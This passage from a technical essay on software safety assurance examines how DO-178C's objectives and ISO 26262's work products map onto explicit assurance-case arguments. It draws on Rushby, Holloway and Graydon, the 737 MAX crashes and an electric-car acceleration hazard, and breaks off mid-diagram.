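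The proposed replacement, "min angle", took the three jets whose combined push came closest to the desired direction. Here it would choose C, D and E, which together push exactly east. But min angle can't score the jets one at a time, because the value of each jet depends on which other two fire with it. The simplest program tries every set of three using a triply nested loop, with one loop for each jet in the set. With 30 jets, for example, max dot product needs 30 dot products, while min angle has to compare 30 × 29 × 28 ÷ 6 = 4,060 sets of three.

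The engineers had obtained the system requirements by working backwards from the simulation code they had used to validate min angle, so the requirements contained the triple loop. Many months into the review, someone discovered that the Shuttle's old computers could not run such a loop in the few milliseconds available. The high-level requirements couldn't specify a faster method, because they had to comply with the system requirements. Rushby thinks an effective program might have been possible if the system requirements had specified only how good the choice of jets had to be.

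Other accounts confirm the setting but not the loop that was too slow. NASA's *Formal Methods Specification and Verification Guidebook for Software and Computer Systems* (1995) summarises the Jet Select trial. The team raised 46 issues, mostly minor, while formalising about 75 pages of requirements. It then wrote a more abstract version based on three pages of high-level requirements, proved 24 properties of it, and raised six more issues, several of them significant. The summary describes the requirements as very mature and does not mention the loop. The only source for the loop is Rushby's recollection, some twenty years later.

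The recollection is plausible, however. The computers were certainly limited. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the application software was too large to fit into one of them at once, so the crew's computers loaded it in sections for different phases of flight. It was also normal for requirements to contain programming decisions. Crow and Di Vito (1996), in *Formalizing Space Shuttle Software Requirements*, describe documents with pseudo-code, flowcharts and "strong implementation biases". The analysts who reviewed changes to these documents were supposed to check whether each change was implementable, correct and testable.

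The story supports the seventh objective, but it also shows that the objective is oddly placed. The loop was in the system requirements, and the high-level requirements reproduced it. They could have passed the reviews for compliance and traceability, and the claim that they correctly represented the system requirements would have been true, but the software would still have been useless. Compatibility with the computer therefore supports the claim that developers can turn these requirements into a working program, and doesn't seem to support the claim of correct representation at all.

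A second problem with deriving layers from the documents is that a document may contain material that doesn't belong at the level its title suggests. A triple loop is a programming decision, which belongs near the bottom of the sequence from airframe to code, but it appeared in a document near the top.

### Importing one claim about the computer

Rushby adds the seventh objective to the argument as another confidence item, labelled "workflow". Each argument step should list the artefacts it refers to, so that people know what to recheck when one of them changes. This step's list contained the system requirements and the high-level requirements, but now it must also include the documentation of the target computer, which is large and likely to change long after the high-level requirements are finished. Every change to that documentation, however irrelevant, would require the step to be rechecked.

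The remedy is to refer to one claim about the computer instead of all its documents. Another branch of the case, concerned with hardware, establishes a claim called "Target Hardware Performance". It states that the computer runs tasks of type *a* every *r* milliseconds, for *d* milliseconds each time, on a processor that averages *s* instructions per second. The branch about requirements imports this claim:

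The claim that the high-level requirements (HLR) correctly represent the system requirements (SR) concerns two documents, the SR and the HLR. It has three claims beneath it: the HLR comply with the SR, the HLR are traceable to the SR, and the HLR are compatible with the target computer. The third is labelled "Workflow" and imports "Target Hardware Performance".

In the hardware branch:
Target Hardware Performance                 (documents: target computer)
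└── Evidence about scheduling and speed
```

(The diagram leaves out the other four confidence items.)

Some invented numbers illustrate what the import does. Suppose the computer runs jet selection for 4 milliseconds in every 40, at 1 million instructions per second. Each run can then use about 4,000 instructions. If examining one set of three jets takes 20 instructions, the 4,060 sets need 81,200 instructions, or about 81 milliseconds, which is about twenty times the time available. An analyst could have done this sum on the first day, knowing nothing else about the computer.

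Changes are also easier to handle. If the manufacturer replaces a connector or the cooling fan, the performance claim stays true and nobody has to reopen the step about requirements. If a different processor halves the speed, the claim no longer holds as written, and the import shows who needs to know. A claim of "at least 1 million instructions per second" would still be true after a change to a faster processor, whereas an exact figure would need correcting.

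The imported claim has to cover what matters, and Rushby's sample claim does not quite do so. It gives an average speed, which isn't enough for a deadline, because a processor with a good average can still be slow in the 4 milliseconds that count. It also omits input/output hardware, which the objective specifically mentions, and memory, which was scarce on the Shuttle. If an engineer changed the input hardware, the performance claim would remain true and the step would stay closed, so a new incompatibility could go unnoticed. Listing all the documents causes too many rechecks, but it does not cause this kind of omission.

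Rushby offers the claim as an example "with suitable values" to be filled in, so these gaps can be fixed. The people who write a claim and those who import it still have to agree on what it means and what it must cover, and they may work for different companies. The hardware may need a full assurance case of its own. *A Structured Assurance Case for COTS AEH* uses Rushby's text notation to outline one for electronic hardware that aircraft makers buy ready-made.

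The import is a cross-link, since a claim in one branch now supports something in another. Rushby describes the result as a tree with cross-links and warns that they must not introduce circular reasoning, which would be easy to do by accident. Suppose the hardware team promises 4 milliseconds for jet selection because all the other software is light enough, and justifies that by citing the claim that the requirements are compatible with the computer. Each branch looks well supported on its own, and the circle is visible only to someone who follows the links between them.

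In logical terms, an imported assumption is just one more premise. "If *a* holds, then *p1* and *p2* imply *c*" means the same as

a AND p1 AND p2 IMPLIES c

One reason to single out assumptions is that other premises may not make sense without them, just as *y/x* has no meaning when *x* is zero. Rushby suggests reading the premises of a step in order, so that each one may assume the earlier ones are true, but not the later ones. "The loop finishes in time" can then rely on an earlier performance claim, but the performance claim can't rely on the loop finishing in time. This rule prevents circular reasoning within a step, although people still have to check for circular reasoning that runs through several branches.

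### Two ways to use "fit for purpose"

By this point the argument has two premises and five confidence items, and Rushby doubts that this is a good balance. Doubts about a case can concern its reasoning or its evidence. An author chooses the reasoning and can change it, so Rushby would rather remove doubts about it than surround them with reassuring extras. (Logical soundness is also one of the four perspectives from which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, assess a whole case.)

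Confidence items cannot make up for a missing premise. Suppose the premises were compliance and accurate algorithms, and traceability were only a confidence item. The premises would then not rule out HLR3 and its landing lights. Good tracing might make a reader more confident in the case, but without traceability as a premise, the conclusion would still not follow.

Rushby therefore tries two other arrangements, both of which collect the five leftover objectives under a new subclaim, that the high-level requirements are fit for purpose. In one of them, this becomes a premise:

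```
HLR correctly represent SR
├── HLR comply with SR
├── HLR are traceable to SR
└── HLR are fit for purpose
    ├── HLR conform to standards
    ├── HLR are compatible with target computer
    ├── HLR are verifiable
    ├── HLR are accurate and consistent
    └── Algorithms are accurate
```

In the other, compliance and traceability are sufficient by themselves, and fitness for purpose only makes the evidence for compliance more credible:

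```
HLR correctly represent SR
├── HLR comply with SR
│   ├── Human review and tracing
│   └── Confidence: HLR are fit for purpose
└── HLR are traceable to SR
```

Rushby labels the top step deductive in both arrangements and has no strong opinion about which is better or closer to what the committee intended. The label is correct only if traceability means looking for the source of each high-level requirement. If the tracing runs from the sources to the high-level requirements instead, HLR3 goes undetected in both arrangements.

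The arrangements give different results when something goes wrong, such as the contradiction between HLR1 and the rule about silence below 200 feet. In the first diagram, the contradiction makes a premise false and the claim loses its support, which seems right. In the second, it undermines the review, which also makes sense because people can't reliably compare a contradictory document with anything. A formal proof would be even worse than a human review, because contradictory statements imply every statement in standard logic. A computer could therefore prove that the high-level requirements satisfy SR1, SR2 and anything else.

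Conformity to standards suits the second arrangement better. Bad formatting can make a review of the requirements less reliable, but it would be strange to conclude from the formatting alone that they fail to represent the system requirements.

The second arrangement also works better for less critical software. At Level A, the most critical level, evidence that the algorithms are accurate has to come from a team other than the one that developed the software. At Level D, where a malfunction can have only minor effects, DO-178C doesn't require this objective. If accurate algorithms are a premise of fitness for purpose, and fitness for purpose is a premise of the main claim, the argument for every Level D project lacks a premise it needs. If accurate algorithms only add confidence, the argument just provides less confidence, which is presumably what the committee intended for less critical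 software.

Neither diagram has a good place for the target computer. In the Jet Select story, a true claim would lose support under the first diagram. Under the second, reviewers would have to trust their comparison of two documents less because a computer was slow, though its speed has no bearing on the comparison. Rushby explains that the claim about high-level requirements connects to an upper case for the claim that the system requirements ensure safety, and to a lower case for the claim that the software correctly implements the high-level requirements. The objective that the computer can run the software fits more naturally in the lower case.

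DO-178C puts this objective among the reviews of high-level requirements for a different reason. That is a sensible time to check it, which Rushby calls "prudent workflow". The engineers on Jet Select lost many months because nobody had checked it. Engineers can thus learn when to check something from an objective's place in the standard, but they need its place in an argument to see what follows if the check fails.

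### Why folders don't form layers

Moving the seventh objective to a folder for the target computer would not help, because the objective is about whether the high-level requirements are compatible with that computer, and so it concerns both. The same problem arises with compliance, which is a relation between two sets of requirements.

The committee could create folders for pairs of artefacts, such as "system requirements and high-level requirements". This would be an improvement and would come close to writing an argument, because someone has to decide which pairs matter and what should be true of each. But some items would still belong in more than one folder, like the MOT certificate. In Rushby's reconstruction, human review and tracing support the compliance claim, and the same tracing records would be obvious evidence for traceability.

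Layers have another requirement, which is that things in one layer rest only on things below. Folders can break this rule even when the claims inside them obey it. Consider three invented claims about a flight computer:

| Level | Claim | Folder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The requirements for jet selection are compatible with the computer | High-level requirements |
| 2 | With every listed task running, the computer has 4 milliseconds left for jet selection | Target computer |
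| 1 | The high-level requirements list every task that the computer will run | High-level requirements |

Each claim rests on the one below it, and there is no loop among the claims. But the requirements folder now rests on the computer folder, which rests on the requirements folder, so the folders can't be numbered in a way that puts each above whatever supports it. This is ordinary and can happen without anyone making a mistake. To restore the levels, one would have to take the claims out of their folders and look at what each one supports.

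A reader also can't tell from a folder what its contents together prove. Rushby built three main arguments from the same seven objectives, and could not say which one the committee would recognise. The faulty argument, with traceability demoted, also uses objectives from that list. An inspector who confirmed that the folder was complete could not tell which of these arguments the project was relying on, or whether it was a worthless one.

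The documents from system requirements to code do come in levels, and each should satisfy the one before it. If the high-level requirements satisfy every system requirement, and the code satisfies all the high-level requirements, then the code satisfies the system requirements. This is a good layered argument, but its claims are about the relations between neighbouring documents, and its conclusion depends on a rule that carries satisfaction from one pair to the next. The folders contain neither the claims nor the rule. Michael Holloway of NASA took up the larger question of whether the rest of DO-178C supports such a chain by reconstructing the argument behind the entire standard.

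### What folders are good for

People who review software usually start with a document. AdaCore, a company that sells tools for critical software, counts 31 explicit review and analysis objectives in the relevant parts of DO-178C and sorts them into eight categories of development data. Someone reviewing the high-level requirements can look up that category and see what to check. An assurance case would be awkward to use for this, since the claims that mention the high-level requirements may be spread over many branches.

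Grouping evidence by artefact also helps auditors. The US Federal Aviation Administration reviews software at several "stages of involvement" during development, so the evidence for each stage has to be ready and easy to find. The slides *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* list artefacts, such as requirements, design, code and trace data, separately from results and reports, such as problem reports and quality assurance records. An auditor checking whether the developers have dealt with all known problems needs the problem reports in one place, whichever claims they bear on.

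Change control requires both approaches. If a developer edits HLR1, everything filed under high-level requirements is a reasonable first list of things to recheck. Rushby relies on the same idea when attaching a list of artefacts to each argument step, and thinks an assurance case should be under configuration control (keeping track of which versions belong together) along with the artefacts it concerns.

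The folder gives only a first list, though. When an engineer replaces the processor, the obvious place to look is the folder for the target computer, but the record showing that the jet selection requirements were compatible with the old processor is filed with the high-level requirements. An experienced engineer may remember this. A newcomer could find the record by following the link from the imported performance claim.

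## All of DO-178C: recovering an argument the standard leaves unstated

The seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements are about a tenth of the 71 in DO-178C, which cover everything from planning to testing. Safety engineers first assign the software to one of five levels, according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. Fewer objectives apply at levels where a failure would do less harm.

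| Level | Worst effect | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition in a decision, showing that it can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 63 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 26 | No rule about code |
| E | None | 0 | No rule about code |

Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), counted the objectives this way, though the usual figure for Level C is 62.

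The last column concerns structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Suppose the warning horn should sound when the aircraft is below 800 feet *and* the landing gear is up, but a programmer writes "or" instead of "and". One test at 500 feet with the gear up runs every statement, which is enough for Level C. Adding a second test at 2,000 feet with the gear down makes the decision false as well as true, which is enough for Level B. The faulty program passes both tests. For Level A, the testers also need cases in which only one of the conditions holds. They find the error when they test at 2,000 feet with the gear up, because the horn sounds when it shouldn't.

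It seems sensible to require more coverage when more is at stake, but that doesn't explain why DO-178C requires these particular amounts. In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012), Holloway looked for an explanation in DO-248C, a companion document with a section on the reasons behind the standard. The reason given for Level C is that the committee "deemed satisfactory" the coverage of every statement, and the reason for Level B is hardly longer. Only the Level A rule comes with some history. It was a compromise between exploring all of the program's logic and doing what was practical, and it drew on experience from three aircraft programmes.

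Missing reasons cause trouble when a developer wants to replace an activity that DO-178C describes, which the standard allows if the certification authority agrees. Suppose a developer wants to prove mathematically that the horn's code meets its requirements, and to skip the tests and the coverage analysis. According to DO-248C, coverage analysis checks how thorough the tests were, but it also helps to reveal functions that nobody intended. The proof removes the need to check the tests' thoroughness, but it might not reveal a stray piece of code that switches on the landing lights, so the developer must still give the authority evidence about unintended functions. DO-248C records the purposes of coverage analysis, but for many other objectives the developer and the authority have to work out for themselves what a replacement must achieve.

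### How NASA extracted the argument

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed in September 2012 to write down the argument that DO-178C implies. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) presents the result, with a full set of diagrams for Levels A to D.

The MITRE Corporation had already turned the previous edition, DO-178B, into an assurance case by giving each chapter its own claim. The top claim was that developers had taken the considerations in DO-178B into account, and one of the claims below it was that they had carried out the software development process as planned. This hierarchy follows the table of contents, and a reader could accept every claim in it without learning why the software would be safe.

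Holloway and Graydon set themselves three rules. They kept to DO-178C's wording wherever they could, speculated as little as possible, and finished the whole argument before judging it. The rules were meant to stop them from writing the argument they wished the standard contained. Surprisingly, the standard's detailed descriptions of activities hardly appear in the resulting argument. Developers may replace those activities, so the argument can't depend on them.

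They also put the objectives that only add confidence into a separate confidence argument, leaving a primary argument about whether the software is correct. In the earlier paper, Holloway gave statement coverage as an example for the confidence argument, since a program can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its statements. In a first sorting of the 71 objectives for Level A, 21 went into the primary argument and 36 into the confidence argument. The remaining 14 only supplied context, for instance by establishing that a document exists.

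### One branch, from the top claim to a review record

The primary argument for Level D is small enough to show whole, with the wording shortened:

```
Software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety
├── High-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements
│   ├── They comply with the system requirements
│   ├── They are accurate and consistent
│   └── They are traceable to the system requirements
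└── Object code satisfactorily refines the high-level requirements
    ├── It complies with them
    ├── It is robust with them
    ├── It is compatible with the target computer
    ├── Any parameter data files are correct and complete
    └── Any partitions in the software keep their integrity
```

(Object code is the program in the form that the computer runs. "Refines" means that a more detailed description still satisfies the less detailed one.)

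The top claim is about safety, but both claims under it are about correctness. Holloway and Graydon justify the step from correctness to safety by assuming that the system requirements given to the software developers are valid and sufficient. If these requirements include everything the software must do for the aircraft to be safe, then meeting them is enough to support the safety claim. The developers must also tell the people responsible for system safety about any requirements they add. In the horn example, this step relies on someone else having correctly chosen 800 feet as the height.

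At the next step down, three objectives support the claim that the high-level requirements refine the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and DO-248C for a reason why these three should be enough and found none. The reason in their diagram is therefore that showing these things "is sufficient for Level D software", which only restates the step. They also had to assume that an agreed definition of "accurate" exists somewhere, because DO-178C doesn't contain one.

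The objective at the bottom of the branch is that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. Its evidence is a document called Software Verification Results, which for the horn might include a reviewer's note that HLR1 satisfies SR1. The same document supports the other two objectives in this branch and several objectives about object code in the other. DO-178C doesn't specify which parts of the document support which objective, so the diagrams cite the whole document each time. If an assessor finds that the reviewers were careless, both main branches are in doubt. Rushby would expect this problem when people sort evidence by document.

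In reconstructing the same part of the standard, Rushby at first treated accuracy and consistency as only adding confidence, whereas here they are a premise. At higher levels, Holloway and Graydon treat all seven objectives for high-level requirements as premises. Both are careful readings of one short section, and we can't tell from the text of the standard which is right.

The confidence argument for Level D has five parts: planning, checks on the verification, configuration management, quality assurance, and dealings with the certification authority. Configuration management has six objectives, the most of any part, and the reasons for them are easier to see than those for most other objectives. For example, if nobody labels the versions of the program, a test report may describe a version that never goes into an aircraft.

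### From Level D to Level A

At Level D, the argument goes directly from high-level requirements to object code, even though the documents have low-level requirements and source code in between. DO-178C has no objectives for the quality of low-level requirements at that level.

Low-level requirements first appear at Level C. Holloway and Graydon initially put them in the primary argument, then moved them to the confidence argument, and several experts on DO-178C agreed with the change. Members of the public who saw the work often asked about it. The arrangement makes sense because, if the object code does everything in the high-level requirements, it makes no difference to the top claim whether the programmers worked from good or bad low-level requirements.

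Nobody can test object code completely. Even a function with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion possible input combinations. Much of the confidence that complicated code meets its high-level requirements must therefore come from the stages between the requirements and the code, where people can check one small refinement at a time. If the low-level requirements were wrong, every premise in the primary argument could still be true, but an assessor would have much less reason to think so.

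The sequence of documents produces layers inside the confidence argument. Low-level requirements refine high-level ones, sometimes through several tiers, and object code refines the low-level requirements. The documents alone did not determine where this chain belonged in the case, so Holloway and Graydon had to decide by asking what it was for, and they changed their minds about where to put it.

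Level C also adds three objectives for high-level requirements, which must be verifiable, conform to the project's standards and contain accurate algorithms. The top claim for Level B rests on the whole Level C claim plus six more objectives, three about verifiability and three about compatibility with the target computer. One of these is the objective behind the Jet Select story. Below Level B, developers needn't check whether the high-level requirements are compatible with the computer, although the finished code must still run on it. This fits Rushby's view that the early check is mainly prudent workflow.

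For about a dozen objectives, Level B also requires independence, meaning that the person who verifies something is not the person who developed it. Level A, which covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, has the same primary argument as Level B. It differs only in requiring more independence and more demanding coverage, which increase confidence in that argument.

### What the argument takes for granted

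After finishing the diagrams, Holloway and Graydon judged the argument reasonable overall, provided that the work outside DO-178C is sound. Safety engineers must supply good system requirements and assign the right level. If they assign Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, the developers can meet all 26 objectives and still be more likely to miss a critical error. If the system requirements are dangerous, following DO-178C may produce software that implements them correctly. Holloway and Graydon also doubted whether safety assessment and software development can stay separate as aircraft depend more on software.

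The argument also depends partly on an assumption about the quality of its evidence. DO-178C lists six characteristics that its documents should have, including completeness, but no objective directly requires developers to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon had to assume that the documents have these characteristics. Like the assumption about hazards in the control system example, this one has no support in the diagram.

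The largest gap in DO-178C is that it does not give the reasons for its objectives. The committee that wrote it tried to write a comprehensive rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on why, and they agreed even less on why an objective should apply at one level and not another. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this is partly why some applicants report being treated differently by different assessors. This is plausible, but the reports are anecdotal.

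The FAA's former chief scientist for software criticised early versions of the reconstruction in detail, and nobody at the public presentations expressed strong doubts that it matched the standard. But the rule against speculation left critics little to object to. Holloway and Graydon expected that everyone would have found something to disagree with if the diagrams had contained real reasons. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the claims are in the right places, but it doesn't show much about whether anyone knows why one claim supports another. The tree has clear levels, but at many steps the reader learns only that the committee considered the premises sufficient.

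### The defence from the safety record

Defenders of DO-178C can reply that the missing reasons haven't mattered. In 2012 and again in 2013, Holloway wrote that no one had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. By then, most developers had followed DO-178B for about two decades. Warning systems that depend heavily on software had also nearly eliminated accidents in which pilots fly serviceable aircraft into the ground. On this view, the committee's experts knew what they were doing, and a sound argument is implicit in the objectives even if nobody has managed to state it.

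The safety record under DO-178C is impressive, and anyone who thinks the standard is worthless has to explain it. But Holloway added that it is hard to predict whether that success will continue without knowing the reasons for it. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, written after a 2014 workshop on whether such standards work, argues that the safety could come from something other than the standard, such as the care that aircraft developers take. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

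The record is also too short to support the strongest claims. Aircraft designers aim for less than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours without one, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target. Pooling many types would give more hours but would mix different programs, editions of the standard and, if the anecdotes are right, strict and lenient assessors.

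The record also doesn't show which objectives prevented accidents. If developers had met all the objectives and had no accidents, one could not tell whether statement coverage had prevented ten accidents or none. The record therefore doesn't help the developer or the authority when a developer wants to replace statement coverage with a proof. Graydon and Holloway also point out that a standard might work better for older systems than for ones with more complex processors or more autonomy.

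Then two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software worked as specified. The main faults were in the specification and in the safety assessment, which assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. Inadequate information and training for pilots also contributed.

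If "software error" means a departure from the requirements, the crashes don't contradict Holloway's statement. They also match the weakness that Holloway and Graydon described in January 2018, nine months before the first crash. DO-178C relies on other people to get the requirements right, and here they didn't, so its defenders can fairly say that this was not a failure of DO-178C.

But then they can't also count the ground-warning systems in its favour. In both cases the developers correctly implemented the function they were given, but the function chosen for the warning systems saves lives and the one specified for MCAS killed people. Either both belong in the record or neither does. If neither does, the remaining evidence is still valuable, but it shows only that developers who follow the standard usually build what the requirements call for, not that the approval process keeps aircraft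 safe.

### The same brakes, assured in two ways

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and colleagues compared two ways to gain assurance in the software of an aircraft's wheel-braking system. One was to build an assurance case, and the other was to follow prescriptive guidelines. They concluded that the approaches complement each other. In their view, an argument is crucial even for developers who follow a prescriptive standard, because it explains how the evidence about the software supports the case for the safety of the system.

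Brakes bring this out because an argument about them has to deal with particular hazards, such as losing all braking on a wet runway. DO-178C's objectives are the same for brake software as for any other software at its level, and none of them refers to these hazards. A developer could meet them all without writing down which requirement prevents the loss of braking or which tests concern it. But someone who starts with the hazard has no ready-made list to work from and could overlook configuration management.

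The comparison covers only one system, and Kelly, whose work shaped GSN, co-wrote it. It shows that an argument makes certain connections visible, but does not measure whether the resulting brakes would be safer.

### Three properties instead of 71 objectives

*Explicate ’78* also contributed to an attempt to replace the list of objectives with something much shorter. At FAA workshops in 2015 and 2016, experts tried to boil down the existing objectives for software, hardware and whole systems into a few "meta-objectives". They ended up with three, which they renamed overarching properties. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), reproduce the exact definitions. In simpler words, they are:

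- Intent: the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want, including what safety and the regulations demand.
- Correctness: the system does what the description says, under the conditions people can foresee.
- Innocuity: any part of the system that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable impact.

Rushby's version of DO-178C rules out the horn's unrequested landing lights, whereas innocuity allows them if the developer shows that they do no unacceptable harm.

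The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 writing criteria for deciding whether a system has the three properties, but case studies revealed deficiencies in approaches based on criteria. In 2019 it published the properties alone, and in 2022 it published an introduction to constructing and assessing arguments that a system has them. The group thus moved from writing a better checklist to asking developers for an explicit argument. Holloway (2019) warns in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* that even the document defining the properties is not official guidance.

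The properties only partly close the gap that the 737 MAX exposed. Intent concerns whether the description itself is right, and the stakeholders' wishes it must capture include the needs identified by the safety assessment. But the definitions state as an assumption that the properties don't cover carrying out that assessment. If the assessment overestimates how quickly pilots will react, developers can argue successfully for all three properties and still have a dangerous system. The argument for intent does, however, give a reviewer an obvious place to ask about pilots.

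Regulators have meanwhile tried another approach to the same goal. In June 2021, a task force led by the FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, produced twenty criteria for deciding whether to accept an alternative to DO-178C. Each criterion describes an intent that the alternative must fulfil, which is the kind of information a developer with an unusual method needs.

Much of the recent work on overarching properties concerns machine learning, where developers train a neural network on data instead of programming its behaviour. Daw and Holloway describe a case study of a network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. The analysts could establish innocuity but couldn't fully establish intent or correctness, because they couldn't show that the data were representative enough. An argument that fails in this way is still useful, since developers can see from it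 what evidence to collect.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, tried the approach on a harder case, a hypothetical system that uses cameras and neural networks to help steer an aircraft onto the centre line of the runway after touchdown. They assumed that the system needed the most critical assurance level, and found the approach promising but in need of more work. As of July 2026, more than ten years after the first workshop, the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards can't handle.

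## ISO 26262: a car safety standard whose documents already come in levels

The order of the documents in DO-178C did not determine where each objective belonged in the argument. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, should be an easier case. Its "work products", the documents and other outputs that developers must produce, run from the whole vehicle down to single components, and each level has its own safety requirements. If evidence sorted by artefact ever forms clean layers without a written argument, it should do so here, so this standard is the hardest test of Rushby's remark.

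The standard was first published in 2011, and a second edition followed in 2018. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. No law requires carmakers to follow it, but Rivett (2018) explains in *Automotive Mechatronic Safety Argument Framework* that the industry treats it as best practice and would rely on it in a product liability case.

Unlike DO-178C, ISO 26262 requires a safety case. The 2011 edition defined this as an argument, based on evidence from the work products, that an item's safety requirements are complete and that the item meets them. An item is a system, or group of systems, that performs a function of the vehicle, such as propulsion. Since the second edition, the safety case must explicitly rest on an argument, according to MISRA (2019), a British-based consortium of carmakers, suppliers, consultancies and academics.

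Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, pointed out that the first edition of ISO 26262 gave no practical guidance on writing or reviewing the safety argument. Most of them worked for carmakers, suppliers or engineering consultancies. They concluded that all systems that comply with the standard share one overall argument, and that the standard doesn't contain it.

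### One hazard at four levels

The example is an electric car. When the driver presses the accelerator, a controller reads the pedal's position and requests a torque (turning force). An inverter then supplies the motor with enough power to produce it. The hazardous event is that the car accelerates by itself during a slow manoeuvre among pedestrians.

Engineers grade such an event on three scales: how often the car is in that situation, how badly people could be hurt, and how hard it would be for anyone to avoid the harm. Here the grades are medium exposure (E3), life-threatening injuries that people would probably survive (S2), and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3). Under the standard, this combination gives an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of B, on a scale from A to D (most demanding).

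The table traces the hazard through the four levels that Birch and colleagues identify. Their example covers only the first two levels, so the requirements in the last two rows are invented.

| Level | Work product | Requirement for the electric car |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goals, for the vehicle in its surroundings | Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than 1 second |
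| Functional safety requirements, for the vehicle and its systems | Functional safety concept | Detect every fault that could cause excessive torque, then limit the torque |
| Technical safety requirements, for the electronic system | Technical safety concept | If the two pedal sensors differ by more than 5% of full travel for 100 milliseconds, limit the torque within another 100 |
| Hardware and software requirements, for components | Hardware and software safety requirements | Give each sensor its own power supply; compare the sensors every 10 milliseconds |

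The functional safety concept contains three checks. The controller compares the readings from two independent pedal sensors, then compares its own torque request with the pedal position. The inverter compares the power it supplies with the torque the controller requested. If any check fails, the electronics hold the output to a fixed limit.

### Meeting a requirement and choosing the right one

At each level, the assurance case must establish both that the car meets the requirement and that it was the right requirement. Tests and inspections mostly establish that the car meets it.

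At the bottom level, an inspector can confirm from the circuit diagram that each pedal sensor has its own power supply. Separate supplies are enough only if nothing else can make both sensors wrong at the same time. If the sensors share a connector and water gets into it, both may give the same false reading, and the comparison will not detect the fault.

One level up, a bench test can show that the system reacts to a 5% difference within 200 milliseconds. To justify the 5%, an engineer has to go back to the safety goal. Suppose acceleration is proportional to pedal travel and full travel gives 4 m/s². A 5% error adds only 0.2 m/s². A 40% threshold would allow errors of up to 1.6 m/s², which is over the limit, even if the software implemented the threshold perfectly.

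The functional safety concept limits torque, but the safety goal limits acceleration, which also depends on the car's mass. Suppose the limiter allows 2,700 newtons of excess force at the wheels. A full car weighing 2,000 kg would gain 1.35 m/s² of acceleration, which is acceptable. With only the driver on board, the car might weigh 1,650 kg, and the same force would add 1.64 m/s², which violates the safety goal even though the limiter works as specified.

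Even the safety goal may be wrong. Birch and colleagues defend theirs by arguing that the driver can stop before hitting anyone if the unintended acceleration stays below the threshold. But the goal as worded permits any excess that lasts less than a second. An extra 5 m/s² for 0.9 seconds would add 16 km/h to the car's speed and carry it 2 metres further than the driver intended, which is a lot near pedestrians. Their argument doesn't cover such a burst. Someone comparing the goal with the argument for it might notice this gap, but a test driver checking the car against the goal would have no reason to object.

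According to Rivett, the standard gives no guidance on how to decide whether a safety goal reduces the risk enough. MISRA's solution is to grade the hazardous event again, assuming the car meets the goal. The goal is adequate if the new grade is "QM" (quality management), which is below ASIL A and calls for no special safety requirements. For the electric car, exposure and severity stay the same, so controllability has to improve from C3 to C1, "simply controllable". At C2, "normally controllable", the event would still rate ASIL A. The engineers therefore need evidence about how drivers react, which tests of the electronics can't provide.

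This method doesn't work for every goal. Rivett describes an air suspension system with the goal that people "shall not be exposed to unacceptable risk" from large errors in height or pressure. The goal is right by definition, because any car that meets it is free of unacceptable risk from that source. But it gives the designers no figure, so they have to decide in the functional safety concept what is acceptable. Two projects can therefore have the same set of documents but answer the same question at different levels.

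The standard does require some checks of whether requirements are right. For example, reviewers must verify that the functional safety concept is consistent with the safety goals and can prevent or mitigate the hazardous event. But Birch and colleagues found that a company would typically have a failure analysis, a requirements database and vehicle test reports, but often no written explanation of how they fitted together. Assessors had to get that explanation from the engineers in long question-and-answer sessions, which also revealed undocumented assumptions. Birch and colleagues were promoting written arguments and did not count cases. However, they were describing their own industry's work, which they had seen as carmakers, suppliers and assessors.

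### Four kinds of claim

A year later, Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2014), in *A Layered Model for Structuring Automotive Safety Arguments*, sorted the claims in a car safety case into four "layers". Here they are with examples for the 5% threshold:

- Rationale: the requirement is the right one. A 5% error is too small to endanger anyone.
- Satisfaction: the physical product meets the requirement. The electronics limit the torque when the sensors differ by more than 5%.
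- Means: the people, methods and tools were suitable. A qualified engineer chose the threshold, and the test equipment was accurate.
- Organisational environment: the company is fit to do such work. Engineers there can delay a launch if a test fails.

These layers cut across the document levels, because the same questions about rationale, satisfaction and means apply to a safety goal, a technical requirement and a line in a software specification. The organisational environment doesn't belong to any document level, since one audit of the company may be relevant to all of them.

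Evidence about a requirement may also come from a different level. In Rivett's version of the argument, the claim that the car achieves its safety goals appears under system design, two stages below the goals. Engineers can't test whether a car keeps to an acceleration limit until they have a physical system to put in it.

Claims about means and environment are mostly confidence claims, since even an unqualified engineer may choose the right threshold. The conclusion depends directly on rationale and satisfaction, as this simplified version of the 2013 argument shows:

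```
Hazardous event 1 poses no unreasonable risk
├── Rationale: achieving safety goal 1 removes the unreasonable risk
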